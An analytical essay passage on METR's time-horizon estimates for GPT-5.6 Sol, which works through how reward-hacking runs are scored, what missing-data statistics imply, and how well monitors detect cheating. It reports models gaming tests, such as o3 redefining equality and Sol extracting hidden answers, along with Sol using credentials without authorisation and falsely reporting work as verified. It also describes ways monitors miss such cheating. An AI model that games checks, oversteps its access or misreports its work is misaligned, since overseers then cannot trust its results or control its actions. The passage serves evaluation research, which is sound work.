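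### Exploits do not get harder as tasks get longer

A time horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes humans. The main objection to the 270-hour figure is that exploiting a test doesn't necessarily take more effort when the task takes humans longer. This objection holds even if cheating is treated as a legitimate skill.

On METR's definition, a ten-hour task is supposed to be harder than a one-hour task because it contains more connected work. METR gives debugging a complex system as a typical long task, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems does not count as a 1,000-hour task, because a person could split the problems among many people or many copies of a model.

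A model that uses an exploit skips the connected work. On another task, o3 redefined "equal" inside the test so that comparing its answer with the correct one always returned true. This took a few lines of code, and would have taken no more whether the correct answer needed a minute of human work or a month.

Suppose a model honestly solves 90% of one-hour tasks and 35% of 16-hour tasks, which gives it a horizon of 8.7 hours. Suppose it also passes half of the runs it would otherwise fail by cheating, regardless of the task's length. If those runs count as successes, its pass rate rises to 95% on the one-hour tasks and 67.5% on the 16-hour tasks, and the fitted curve puts its horizon at about 40 hours.

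The 40-hour estimate is wrong even by the scorer's own rules. With this trick, the model passes at least half of its runs on tasks of any length, so it has no 50% horizon. The 40 hours comes from drawing a falling curve through two points when the real pass rate levels off. Only the 8.7-hour estimate is evidence of how much skilled work the model can do.

Real exploits are messier than this, and some long tasks may be better protected than short ones. The available evidence suggests that a test's design strongly affects how often models cheat. METR found that o3 cheated more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, its set of open-ended machine-learning tasks, as on HCAST. METR thought this might be because the model could read the whole scoring function on the RE-Bench tasks. But those tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran them with different harnesses.

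Larger tasks may be easier to cheat on. *SpecBench* (2026), a test of coding agents on large programs, measures reward hacking as a gap in percentage points that a model's visible validation score doesn't show. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks whose reference solution has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points on tasks with more than 25,000 lines. Lines of code are not the same as human time, but if cheating on METR's tasks follows a similar pattern, counting cheating runs as successes adds most of the extra passes to the longest tasks, where they lengthen the horizon most.

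Even for someone who cares about results by any means, a fair time horizon would have to allow cheating by both people and the model. METR pays its testers more for better scores, yet in 2025 it knew of only one case in which a tester had cheated the way models do, so the human times are for honest work. If METR let skilled people exploit the tests too, many of the long tasks would probably take them little time, and Sol's horizon on that scale might be far from 270 hours.

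### Why METR says only "beyond 270"

METR trusts its suite only up to about 16 hours. The longest tasks take about 30 hours, and 270 hours is more than three doublings beyond that, so METR has no results there to check the curve against. Readers also can't tell from "beyond 270 hours" whether the curve reached 50% at 271 hours or at 2,000.

METR doesn't explain why it gave no exact figure or interval, but it was probably because they would have been absurd. In the worked example, the invented model passed 13 of its 20 runs on 16-hour tasks when its cheating counted as success, and its horizon was 47 hours. If only those 20 runs are redrawn at random, as in METR's bootstrap, the upper end of the 95% interval is 17 passes. With 17 passes, the curve is so flat that the horizon is about 520,000 hours, or 250 years of full-time work. In about 1% of draws, the model does at least as well on the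 long tasks as on the short ones, so no horizon exists.

### The gap in earlier models

Dividing a model's time horizon with cheating counted as success by its horizon with cheating counted as failure gives a rough idea of how much the scoring choice matters for that model. Three OpenAI models have both estimates.

| Model | Cheating as failure | Cheating as success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | about 2.75 hours | about 3.8 hours | 1.4 |
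| GPT-5.4 (April 2026) | about 5.7 hours | about 13 hours | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | about 11.3 hours | beyond 270 hours | at least 24 |

The GPT-5.4 pair of figures is the least reliable. It comes from Smith's article *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, which is labeled "AI-Generated" and credits the figures to an unnamed observer. The article also makes the common mistake of treating the time horizon as the time a model can work unattended.

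Smith points out that the 13-hour figure would put GPT-5.4 just ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, which scored about 12 hours. That comparison is unfair because it counts GPT-5.4's cheating runs as successes but scores Opus 4.6 under the standard rule. Ranking Sol's 270 hours against other models' standard scores is unfair for the same reason.

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) gives a single horizon estimate for o3 of about an hour and a half, with successful cheating scored as zero. It estimates that o3 cheated in roughly 1% of all attempts, but METR detected successful tampering in 5 of 24 attempts at the graphics-chip task. GPT-5's usual figure is also a single estimate.

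A ratio of 2.3 is large, but other weaknesses in the method could have effects of similar size. ErnestScribbler calculated that horizons would move by the same factor if METR's human times were all too long or all too short by about as much as individual people's times differ. Such an error would shift both of a model's scores together, so it could not produce the gap between them. Still, the comparison suggests that the scoring of cheating was one of several big uncertainties for GPT-5.4, whereas for Sol it outweighs all the others.

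The same amount of cheating has a far greater effect on a stronger model's time horizon. In the worked example, an extra 15 percentage points on the 16-hour tasks nearly double the horizon if the success rate starts at 35%, but multiply it by nearly 40 if the rate starts at 65%. Sol could therefore have cheated exactly as often as GPT-5.4 and still have had a much wider gap, so the ratios in the table don't establish that cheating grew enormously in seven months.

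METR's testing also changed. It ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on an older suite of 170 tasks, before it corrected the mistake that had made its curves too flat. To find cheating, it had GPT-5 screen 385 runs. GPT-5 flagged 27, and human reviewers confirmed 14, about 4% of all the runs. The same screening had caught 95% of the cheating in a set of known examples, but that set could include only cheating that someone had already found. METR now describes a broader search that uses language models, keywords and manual flagging, followed by review by several people. Finding more cheating lowers the score that counts cheating as failure but doesn't change the score that counts it as success, so the gap between them can widen even if models behave the same way.

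The gap also doesn't show whether models' ability to solve tasks without cheating has been growing unnoticed, because the ratio would be the same whether Sol could have solved all of the tasks on which it cheated or none of them. The three pairs do show that the rule for scoring cheating determined Sol's result, while it mattered little for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

Three models from one company are also too few to establish a trend, and the gap may not keep widening. *SpecBench* found less reward hacking in more capable models, with capability measured by a general knowledge test. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If later models show a narrower gap, evaluators will have to check that the cheating has really stopped. METR warned in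 2025 that penalising the cheating a monitor catches can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

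## Discarding cheating runs: about 71 hours

When METR leaves out the runs in which Sol cheated and fits its curve to the rest, it gets a 50% time horizon of about 71 hours. This treatment makes a less extreme assumption about Sol's honest ability than the other two. But it leaves several long tasks with no runs, so the estimate is extremely uncertain, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

### The case for treating a cheating run as missing

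When Sol extracted the hidden source code that contained a task's answer, METR couldn't tell from that run whether Sol could have worked the answer out. On this view, a cheating run should be treated as missing data rather than as a pass or a fail, and an estimate of honest ability should rest on the runs in which Sol kept to the rules.

Evaluators already discard some spoiled runs. METR often has to restart runs because its infrastructure breaks, and nobody would count a server crash as the model's failure. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which measures reward hacking in games, applies the same idea to cheating. To measure an agent's ability to win without hacking, the paper uses a "hack-free win rate", which is the agent's chance of winning a game given that it did not hack in that game.

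In the earlier formula, *p* = *s* + *cq*, discarding leaves a share *s* of honest successes among a share 1 − *c* of clean runs, so the success rate on a task becomes

$$p = \frac{s}{1-c}$$

Discarding cheating runs is the same as setting *q*, the chance that a cheating run would have succeeded honestly, to the success rate in the clean runs. The invented model in the worked example passed 7 of its 14 clean runs on 16-hour tasks, so discarding its six cheating runs amounts to assuming that three of them would have succeeded honestly. That is more moderate than assuming that none or all six would have, but the assumption is easy to overlook because nobody has to score the discarded runs.

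### What "missing at random" means for Sol

*Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) shows when an analyst can safely ignore why data are missing. Two conditions apply to a curve like METR's, which is fitted to make the observed results as probable as possible. The data must be "missing at random", meaning that the chance that a value is missing does not depend on the value itself, given everything the analyst has observed. The quantities that govern which data go missing must also be separate from the ones the analyst wants to estimate.

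For Sol, the missing value is whether a cheating run would have succeeded without cheating. METR's curve uses only the length of each task, so the condition is that, among tasks of the same length, cheating runs would have succeeded honestly as often as the other runs did. Sol can cheat more on long tasks without violating this condition, but not more in runs it would otherwise have failed, or in runs it would otherwise have solved, among tasks of the same length.

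A server crash probably meets the condition, because servers don't crash more often when the model is stuck. The model cheats in response to the task, so there is much less reason to expect cheating to be unrelated to how the run was going.

Without the assumption, the clean runs are consistent with a wide range of success rates. Manski (1989), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, showed that when some outcomes are missing but every outcome must lie within known limits, the average must lie within limits too. Because each run either succeeds or fails, these limits are the success rates under METR's other two treatments, which are 35% and 65% on the invented model's 16-hour tasks, and discarding the cheating runs gives a rate between them.

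The gap between Manski's limits equals the share of cheating runs, here 30 percentage points. More runs of the same tasks would not narrow the gap if the model kept cheating at the same rate. If every run on a task is a cheating run, the limits are 0% and 100%, so the results do not constrain estimates of the model's honest ability on that task.

### Which way the estimate could be wrong

METR's curve is a logistic regression, and medical researchers often fit the same kind of curve after dropping patients with incomplete records. *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Exposure Odds Ratios in Complete Records Logistic Regression* (Bartlett, Harel and Carpenter, 2015) explains how dropping records affects the curve. Applied to METR's data, if the chance that a run is missing depends only on the length of the task, the whole curve is right, given enough data. If that chance depends only on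 whether the run would have succeeded, the slope is right but the curve is too high or too low. If it depends on both, the slope is usually wrong too.

The differences have a large effect on a time horizon. Suppose another invented model can solve 90% of one-hour tasks and 60% of 16-hour tasks without cheating, which gives it a true horizon of about 30 hours. The table shows the horizon an evaluator would calculate from its clean runs under four patterns of cheating.

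| Runs in which the model cheats | Clean success, 1-hour tasks | Clean success, 16-hour tasks | Horizon from clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all 16-hour runs, regardless of outcome | 90% | 60% | about 30 hours |
| Half of the runs it would have failed, at both lengths | 95% | 75% | about 88 hours |
| Half of the 16-hour runs it would have failed | 90% | 75% | 256 hours |
| Half of the 16-hour runs it would have solved | 90% | 43% | about 12 hours |

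If Sol cheats when it is stuck, the clean runs are the ones that were going well, so 71 hours is too high, possibly by a lot. When the invented model cheats in half of the runs it would otherwise fail, at both task lengths, the curve keeps its slope and the horizon is roughly three times too long. When it cheats this way only on long tasks, the curve also gets flatter and the horizon is more than eight times too long. Sol probably cheated mostly on long tasks, so the larger error is more relevant to it.

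Sol may instead cheat wherever it comes across an exploitable flaw in a test, however hard the task is. The clean runs would then resemble the cheating runs, as in the table's first row, and discarding them the cheating runs would cause little bias. *SpecBench* lends this account some support, because it attributes the increase in reward hacking on larger programs more to the growing number of parts that must work together than to difficulty.

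Discarding cheating runs could also make the 71-hour estimate too low. Some exploits take skill to find, and Sol may be more likely to find both a flaw and a proper solution when it studies the environment closely. Sol might also take a shortcut to save effort on a task it could have done properly. In either case, the remaining runs would include too few of Sol's best attempts.

Counting cheating runs by task length wouldn't show which of these happened, because all but one of the patterns in the table involve cheating only on long tasks. Bartlett and colleagues recommend checking what the missing records have in common, but warn that these checks can't be definitive and that analysts also need to know how the data came to be missing. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about METR's published runs. Its analysis depends on task selection not distorting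 the mix of difficulties in certain ways, and outcomes alone can't confirm that.

### Losing runs and losing whole tasks

Discarding cheating runs distorts the estimate much more when it removes every run of a task than when it removes only some. Suppose a suite has two 16-hour tasks with equal weight, and a model's chance of succeeding without cheating is 80% on the easier one and 20% on the harder one, for an average of 50%. If the model cheats in five of its six runs on the harder task, the remaining run still carries that task's full weight in METR's formula. As long as cheating is unrelated to success within each task, the estimate will be noisy but right on average. If the model cheats in all six, the harder task drops out of the estimate, which becomes 80%.

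The second case only requires that the model always cheats on one task and that this task is harder than others of the same length. The 71-hour estimate therefore depends on whether the tasks that METR lost were typical of long tasks. If they were harder than other long tasks, the estimate is too high even if cheating within each task was random.

### Why the interval reaches 11,400 hours

Even if the lost tasks were typical, METR would have little evidence for estimating the far end of the curve. Before METR discarded any runs, the suite already had far fewer very long tasks than short and medium ones, as Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra, who works at METR, also attributed the wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6 to the model having nearly exhausted the suite. Discarding the cheating runs removed some of the few tasks that could still test a strong model,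 so the shorter tasks largely determine the curve.

An extreme invented case shows how unstable such a projection is. A model solves 90% of one-hour tasks. The longest tasks on which it has clean runs take people four hours, and it has 20 such runs. The table gives its horizon if 15, 16 or 17 of those 20 runs succeed.

| Passes on 4-hour tasks | 50% time horizon | Predicted success on 16-hour tasks |
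|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 (75%) | 16 hours | 50% |
| 16 of 20 (80%) | about 43 hours | 64% |
| 17 of 20 (85%) | about 724 hours | 78% |

One more pass in 20 raises the horizon from 43 hours to 724. The curve falls only slightly between one hour and four, and the evaluator must extrapolate from that drop to find where it reaches 50%. If the drop is half as large, task length has to double twice as many times before the curve reaches 50%.

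Uncertainty of a few percentage points in Sol's success rate on medium-length tasks is enough to produce an interval like METR's. If success on one-hour tasks is fixed at 90%, a horizon of 13 hours corresponds to about 73% success on four-hour tasks, 71 hours to about 81%, and 11,400 hours to about 87%. Sol's real success rates may be quite different.

The table's last column shows why METR called the lost tasks informative. The highest and lowest of the three curves are 10 percentage points apart at four hours but 28 points apart at 16 hours. A modest number of runs without cheating on different 16-hour tasks could rule out at least one of the curves.

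The projection also relies on the curve having the right shape. Bartlett and colleagues' reassuring result for data missing according to task length assumes the right shape, although they expect slight errors in shape to cause only slight bias. Failures on very easy tasks flatten a strong model's curve, and they have more influence when there are fewer long tasks to pull it down. METR's interval doesn't account for the curve having the wrong shape, because every bootstrap draw uses the same type of curve.

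Only the lowest part of the interval, from 13 to 16 hours, is within the range where METR trusts its suite. The clean runs are some evidence that Sol's horizon was at least in the low teens, provided the cheating wasn't concentrated in runs or tasks that Sol would have failed. They provide almost no evidence about how much longer it was.

### Why more clean runs elsewhere don't help

METR could easily collect more clean runs on the tasks where Sol rarely cheated, but they would do little to replace the lost tasks, because a model's runs on the same task usually all have the same result. This happened in 83% of cases in Nguyen and Fithian's data, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

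The agreement is more striking on tasks near a model's horizon. GPT-5's runs all succeeded or all failed on about two thirds of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. If it had had a 50% chance of success on each of these tasks, six independent runs would have all succeeded or all failed on only about 3% of them.

If GPT-5 had an even chance on the remaining third of tasks, six runs on one task would estimate its average success rate at that length about as precisely as 1.4 single runs on different tasks. Even unlimited runs on one task would be equivalent to no more than 1.5. Repeating a task mainly improves the measurement of that task, but METR needs to know how success varies across tasks.

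Zhao cites an analysis by Alfredo Agustín Merlet Echavarría as another sign of this agreement. On Time Horizon 1.1, the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time is, on average, only about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. It would be about eight times shorter if runs were independent, all tasks of the same length were equally difficult, and the slope were 0.55, as in the first worked example with cheating runs discarded.

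Runs might also agree because METR started them together and they shared some technical problem. Zhao compared pairs of runs from the same batch with pairs from different batches and found no sign that same-batch pairs agreed more often. The test would usually miss a small effect, but the result fits the simpler explanation that some tasks suit a model and others don't.

The same agreement makes discarding more defensible for tasks that keep at least one clean run. If Sol nearly always solves a task or nearly always fails it, one clean run is a good guide to how the discarded runs would have ended without cheating, even if Sol cheated mainly in runs that were going badly. Most of the bias would then come from tasks left with no clean runs and from any cheating that METR missed.

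The best replacement for the lost tasks would be new long tasks without exploitable flaws. Rerunning the lost tasks could also help, because cheating in all six runs of a task doesn't prove that Sol always cheats on it. If Sol cheated 90% of the time, it would cheat in all six runs slightly more than half the time, and METR would need about ten more runs, on average, to get a clean one.

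## Whether Sol could have solved the tasks honestly, and whether all the cheating was found

The three treatments assume different values of *q*, the chance that a run in which Sol cheated would have succeeded honestly. METR's test did not measure *q*. Evidence from earlier models and from Sol's other work suggests that it was closer to zero than to one, because models seem to cheat most when a task is hard, but this evidence does not give a number. The estimates of 11 and 71 hours also depend on how much of the cheating METR found. Published tests of automatic detectors suggest that they miss between an eighth and three tenths of cheating, and perhaps more when a model hides it.

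### Earlier models and hard tasks

METR's June 2025 study of reward hacking covered older models. One of them, OpenAI's o3, cheated rarely on HCAST but in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the models knew that cheating went against the user's intentions and cheated anyway.

Telling a model not to cheat can make cheating rarer but doesn't reliably prevent it. In other researchers' tests, one of which adapted a RE-Bench task, o3 often cheated even when told not to. The instruction adds little information if a model already predicts that the user would object.

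A model can knowingly cheat on a task it could have solved, so none of this is strong evidence about *q*. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, is more useful because it gives some evidence of when agents cheat. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and collected incidents from public system cards, the companies' private reports and its own tests. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the finding that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete the task "or appear to do so".

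The newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* counts 44 incidents. These are a collection of known cases, so they can't show how common such behaviour is. On the hardest tasks in METR's own tests, the agents had cheated in 16% of the runs that appeared to succeed, and METR treats this figure as a minimum.

Even that small share could badly distort a time horizon. If 16% of the invented model's recorded passes on 16-hour tasks were cheating runs, counting them as failures would cut its horizon from 47 hours to about 21.

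METR's finding most naturally suggests that agents cheat because they are stuck. That would make *q* low and be evidence against both the 71-hour and the 270-hour estimates. But hard tasks may also have more flaws to exploit, and if a model exploits one early, the run may not show whether it could have solved the task honestly. The agents in the Frontier Risk Report were also not the version of Sol that METR tested in June.

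### What OpenAI observed in Sol

In its July system card, OpenAI traces Sol's misbehaviour in coding work to two tendencies. The first is overeagerness to complete the task, which leads Sol to work around restrictions. This suggests a low *q*. The second is a permissive reading of instructions, in which Sol treats an action as allowed unless someone has clearly prohibited it. This could produce shortcuts on easy tasks as well, which would suggest a high *q*.

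OpenAI's examples mostly look like overeagerness. In one, a job that Sol was supposed to keep running could not read its files, so Sol used stored login credentials without the user's authorisation. In another, Sol wrote in a research draft that an equation had been computed and verified, although it knew this was untrue. OpenAI also reports tests with broken tools and impossible coding tasks. Sol often recognised in its reasoning that its tools weren't working, but sometimes still presented unverified work as finished.

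On an impossible task, *q* is zero by design. Those tests therefore show that Sol sometimes misreports its work when it can't succeed, but they don't measure how often it cheats on tasks it could solve honestly.

The system card also explains how OpenAI estimated the rate of strongly objectionable behaviour, about one coding task in 400. OpenAI took real coding sessions in which its staff had used GPT-5.5 or an early version of Sol, cut each one off partway, and had the finished Sol continue while another model simulated the tools. An automatic monitor then graded the last turn for misbehaviour from 0 to 4. It gave a grade of 3 in about 0.25% of cases (0.00251, according to Transformer). OpenAI has never seen Sol reach grade 4, which it reserves for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan.

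The simulation was fairly realistic. When OpenAI asked a copy of Sol to pick the real session out of a pair, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. But the 0.25% rate is a poor guide to what happened in METR's test, because it leaves out most of the relevant behaviour. OpenAI says the misbehaviour it finds is most often of low severity, such as overclaiming success. A run that passed a test by a forbidden shortcut might get a grade of 1 or 2 and not count towards the rate. The rate also covers only final turns, so it misses anything Sol did earlier or would have done later.

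### Prompts, wording and a developer's account

METR (2026) cautions that prompts and task wording can affect cheating rates, and OpenAI's experience supports this. OpenAI found that Sol's misbehaviour could be more pronounced under system prompts that stress sustained persistence, and it suspects that Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings is part of the cause. Training also matters, since OpenAI's newer model GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

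Sol's cheating rate in METR's test therefore depended on the model, the harness and the instructions, and so did *q*. If a stricter prompt stopped Sol from taking shortcuts on tasks it could do, but Sol still cheated when it was stuck, the cheating rate would fall. *q* would fall too, because most of the remaining cheating runs would be ones that Sol would have failed without cheating. An evaluator who measured *q* under one prompt couldn't assume it was the same under another.

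The developer jumploops, who caught Sol cheating on Terminal-Bench 2.1, also informally described its behavior in a very different set-up, where a supervising agent passed work to other agents and checked what they returned. Jumploops found Sol much harder to steer than GPT-5.5. On one programming task, Sol stuck to its own interpretation of what inputs the program should accept, regardless of the instructions, especially at high reasoning settings. The smaller models Terra and Luna were easy to correct on the same task.

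GPT-5.5 had scored 88.8% in the same developer's runs with OpenAI's ordinary coding tool, so it could pass about 79 of the 89 tasks. Any of those 79 that Sol cheated on were probably within its ability, while cheating on the other ten would suggest that it was stuck. The developer's report is one person's account of one heavily tuned system, so it is weak evidence of how often Sol cheats. It also may not apply to METR's suite. Terminal-Bench found that the usual loophole in its earlier version, Terminal-Bench 2.0, was finding solutions on the internet, whereas METR's two published examples from Sol involved tests and source code hidden within the task. Terminal-Bench gives cheating runs a score of zero, as does METR's standard method.

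### How detection errors move the estimates

METR searches for cheating in two stages. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and human reviewers then decide which of them to re-score, according to METR's account of how it runs an evaluation.

The second stage can correct false alarms but reviews only flagged runs, so the remaining errors are more likely to be missed cheating than honest runs marked as cheating. Some false positives probably remain, because reviewers have to judge whether a model broke a rule on purpose, forgot it, or found a legitimate but unusual solution.

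The invented model has 7 honest successes, 7 honest failures and 6 cheating runs on 16-hour tasks. The table shows how much one mistake by an evaluator can change the model's calculated 50% time horizon.

| Detection error | Cheating as failure | Cheating discarded | Cheating as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7 hours | 16 hours | 47 hours |
| One cheating run missed | 10.4 hours | 19 hours | 47 hours |
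| One honest success flagged | 7.4 hours | 13 hours | 47 hours |
| One honest failure flagged | 8.7 hours | 20 hours | 47 or 91 hours |

Missing a cheating run lengthens the horizon both under the standard method and when the evaluator discards cheating runs. Flagging an honest success as cheating shortens both estimates. Neither error changes the estimate that counts cheating as success, because the run counts as a success either way.

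Flagging an honest failure has no effect under the standard method, because the run already counts as a failure. If the evaluator discards the run instead, the success rate among the remaining runs goes up. In the last column, the horizon stays at 47 hours if only recorded passes count as successes, but rises to 91 hours if every flagged run counts as a success.

### How much cheating the detectors miss

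The best published error rates for detecting reward hacking come from METR. MALT, a dataset METR (2025) released in October 2025, contains 10,919 records of agents working on 403 tasks, mostly from HCAST and RE-Bench. People reviewed 2,690 of the records by hand. METR then had language models look for reward hacking and compared their verdicts with the human labels.

The best monitor, built on GPT-5, caught 87% of the reward hacking when METR set it to raise false alarms on 5% of honest runs. METR chose 5% because its staff could check about that many false alarms during an evaluation.

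Six runs on each of 228 tasks make 1,368 runs. Suppose a model cheated in 100 of them. A monitor with those error rates would flag 87 of the cheating runs and about 63 honest ones, leaving reviewers about 150 runs to read. The other 13 cheating runs would go into the results uncorrected unless a keyword search or a staff member found them.

Other detectors have similar or worse records. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) tested two on a different collection of agent runs. At the same 5% false alarm rate, a small trained classifier caught 83% of the reward hacking and a language model acting as judge caught 71%. *RewardHackWatch*, by the developer aerosta, reports an F1 score of 89.7% on 5,391 records from MALT. F1 combines the share of cheating caught with the share of alarms that were correct, so this score can't be compared directly with METR's 87%.

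In the invented example, if reviewers found six cheating runs at a catch rate of 87%, they probably missed about one more. One of the seven apparent honest successes would then be false, and the standard horizon should be 7.4 hours instead of 8.7. At a catch rate of 71%, they would have missed two or three, and the horizon should be about 6 hours. These errors matter, but they are small compared with the effect of choosing how to treat cheating runs, which can change the same model's horizon from 8.7 to 47 hours.

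The real catch rate for Sol could be much lower than on MALT, though. MALT has only 103 natural examples of reward hacking, and METR found them through odd scores, keyword searches and some automatic screening, so the 87% is a catch rate only for cheating that these methods could find. METR also left 8,229 unreviewed records, which it presumed honest, out of its error rate calculations. It estimates that about 6% of them, nearly 500, have the wrong label, though not all of those are necessarily reward hacking.

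Monitors missed some obvious cheating on MALT. In one run, a model tampered with the clock that timed its program, and a monitor built on OpenAI's o4-mini gave the run a suspicion score of zero. During its evaluation of GPT-5, METR used other means to find a few obvious cases that its monitors had missed. This supports METR's use of several kinds of flag, but METR has not published an error rate for the whole process.

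Monitors may also work less well on Sol than on the older models in MALT. In MALT, letting the monitor read a model's reasoning made little difference to catching reward hacking, probably because the cheating was visible in the code. Access to the reasoning seems to matter more for Sol. According to Forkast, the UK's AI Security Institute found that monitors restricted to Sol's actions were significantly less reliable than those that read its reasoning. But on impossible coding tasks, OpenAI found that a monitor restricted to reasoning caught less of Sol's dishonesty than of GPT-5.5's, because the false claim often appeared only in the final answer.

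METR could see Sol's raw reasoning as well as its actions, so it was better placed than most evaluators to catch the cheating. If it still missed half, six of the invented model's seven apparent honest successes would be hidden cheating runs, and its standard horizon would be about 3.3 hours instead of 8.7. The published error rates don't suggest that METR missed that much, but they come from models whose cheating was probably easier to catch.

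### Repairing the tasks and running them again

The most direct way to find *q* is to remove the opportunity to cheat. METR would repair the flaws in the tasks on which Sol cheated, for instance by keeping answers and hidden tests out of the model's reach until the run is over, and then run the same version of Sol on them again. With *s* for the share of honest successes in the original runs and *c* for the share of cheating runs, a success rate of *p* on the repaired tasks would give

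$$q = \frac{p - s}{c}$$

In the invented example, *s* is 35% and *c* is 30%. Each possible result of 20 new runs on the repaired 16-hour tasks implies a value of *q* and a horizon.

| Passes on repaired tasks | Implied *q* | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 20 (35%) | 0 | 8.7 hours |
| 8 of 20 (40%) | 0.17 | 10.4 hours |
| 10 of 20 (50%) | 0.5 | 16 hours |
| 13 of 20 (65%) | 1 | 47 hours |

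Twenty runs would be too few if they were independent. A 50% success rate would be uncertain by about 22 percentage points either way, and a difference of only 15 points would imply a *q* of zero or one. METR could learn more by comparing results task by task. A model's runs on one task usually all succeed or all fail, so even two or three honest attempts at a repaired task would be good evidence of whether the cheating runs would have succeeded without cheating.

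The comparison would be fair only if the repaired task were as hard to solve honestly as the original. This is not always easy to achieve. Removing the interim submissions that Sol exploited on one task, for example, would also take useful feedback away from an honest model and might make the task harder for everyone. METR could check by giving both versions to a model that rarely cheats. If that model's success rate changed, the repair would have altered the difficulty, and METR might have to time people on the task again.

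METR would also need to keep the same harness and wording, allow enough text for a full solution, and search the new runs for cheating, because Sol might find another flaw. Adding a stern instruction would be easier than repairing the task, but if detected cheating then fell, METR couldn't be sure whether Sol was following the rules or hiding its cheating better.

This would be similar to METR's normal work. METR already restarts runs when a task needs fixing, and it estimates that about 1,000 runs take only a day when nothing breaks. Most of the effort would go into finding and fixing the flaws.

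METR mentioned no such rerun when it published Sol's results in June, and Transformer mentions none in its account of the test. New tasks, like those Kinniment and colleagues used in November, can improve the measurement of a model's ability, but they can't show how Sol's cheating runs on the old tasks would have ended if it hadn't cheated.

*When Benchmarks Become Adversarial* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a small private benchmark by AlphaSignal that comes closer in design, because it adds its hidden tests only at scoring and blocks network access. Sol succeeded in all 18 coding attempts, so it can write working code when these shortcuts are unavailable. But it needed only about a minute per attempt, which suggests that the tasks were far shorter than the ones on which METR's three estimates diverge.

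## What a suite with few long tasks can measure

METR's suite has very few tasks long enough to locate the task length at which Sol's success rate falls to half, and this would remain a problem even if METR knew how every cheating run would have ended without cheating. When cheating runs count as failures, the estimate is 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours, a factor of eight. Discarding those runs raises the estimate to 71 hours, about six times as long. The shortage of long tasks alone can therefore produce about as much uncertainty as the choice between counting cheating runs as failures and discarding them.

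### The long end of the suite

Of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, 31 take people eight hours or more, and only about five take 16 hours or more. None takes over 30 hours, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Another 66 tasks are very short, and dropping them changes every horizon by less than 10%. The total of 228 therefore overstates how much evidence there is about a strong model.

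METR had already tried to fix this. The previous suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR more than doubled that number in January. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR said at the time that the new suite still had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. If a model solves nearly every task in the suite, its horizon is beyond the suite's range, and its results give little information about how far.

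Consider a hypothetical model that never cheats and solves 90% of one-hour tasks. The suite has five 16-hour tasks, and the model either always solves or always fails each one. If it solves two of the five, its horizon is about 10 hours. If it solves three, the horizon is 30 hours, and if it solves four, about 1,800. METR's real curve is steadier because METR's suite has many tasks between one and 16 hours, but those tasks can't show where a model starts to fail if it fails only on longer ones.

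### Claude Mythos Preview and the 16-hour limit

On 8 May 2026, METR warned on its measurements page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. The same day, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the page, with an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours and a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

METR had the same problem with Sol seven weeks later, along with the dispute over scoring. The top of the Mythos interval is about 6.5 times the bottom, and METR gave a minimum instead of an exact estimate. Its interval for Opus 4.6 was even wider, with the top about 12 times the bottom. Writing about Opus 4.6 in March, Cotra said it was already very hard to tell different levels of capability apart in this range.

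The suite therefore can't establish whether Mythos Preview or Sol has the longer time horizon, even under METR's standard rule. Sol's interval of 5 to 40 hours overlaps most of Mythos Preview's.

### What longer tasks would fix

More long tasks would narrow each of Sol's intervals. Whether they would also bring the three estimates closer together depends on whether Sol could cheat on the new tasks.

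The invented model from the earlier worked example shows the difference. It solves 90% of one-hour tasks. On 16-hour tasks, 35% of its runs succeed honestly and another 30% pass by cheating. Suppose the evaluator adds 256-hour tasks, of which the model honestly solves about 3%, and weights all three lengths equally.

| Tasks in the suite | Cheating as failure | Cheating as success |
|---|---|---|
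| 1 and 16 hours | 8.7 hours | about 47 hours |
| 1, 16 and 256 hours, no cheating on the longest | 8.7 hours | about 20 hours |
| 1, 16 and 256 hours, 30% cheating on the longest | 8.7 hours | about 61 hours |

If the model can't cheat on the new tasks, its failures lower the curve, and the higher estimate falls from more than five times the lower one to a little over twice. If it cheats on them as often as on the 16-hour tasks, the gap gets slightly wider. The 61-hour estimate would then lie between tested lengths, but the evaluator would still have to decide how to score runs in which the model cheated.

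Part of the twenty-four-fold spread in Sol's estimates probably comes from the suite having so few long tasks. I would guess that a suite with plenty of well-protected 100-hour tasks would have lowered the 270-hour estimate considerably, but nobody can calculate by how much without knowing how Sol would have done on them.

### Errors in the human times

Only 5 of METR's 31 tasks of eight hours or more have human times measured from people who did them. The other 26 have estimated times. The older suite had measured times for 6 of its 14 long tasks, so METR added long tasks without adding any measured times for them.

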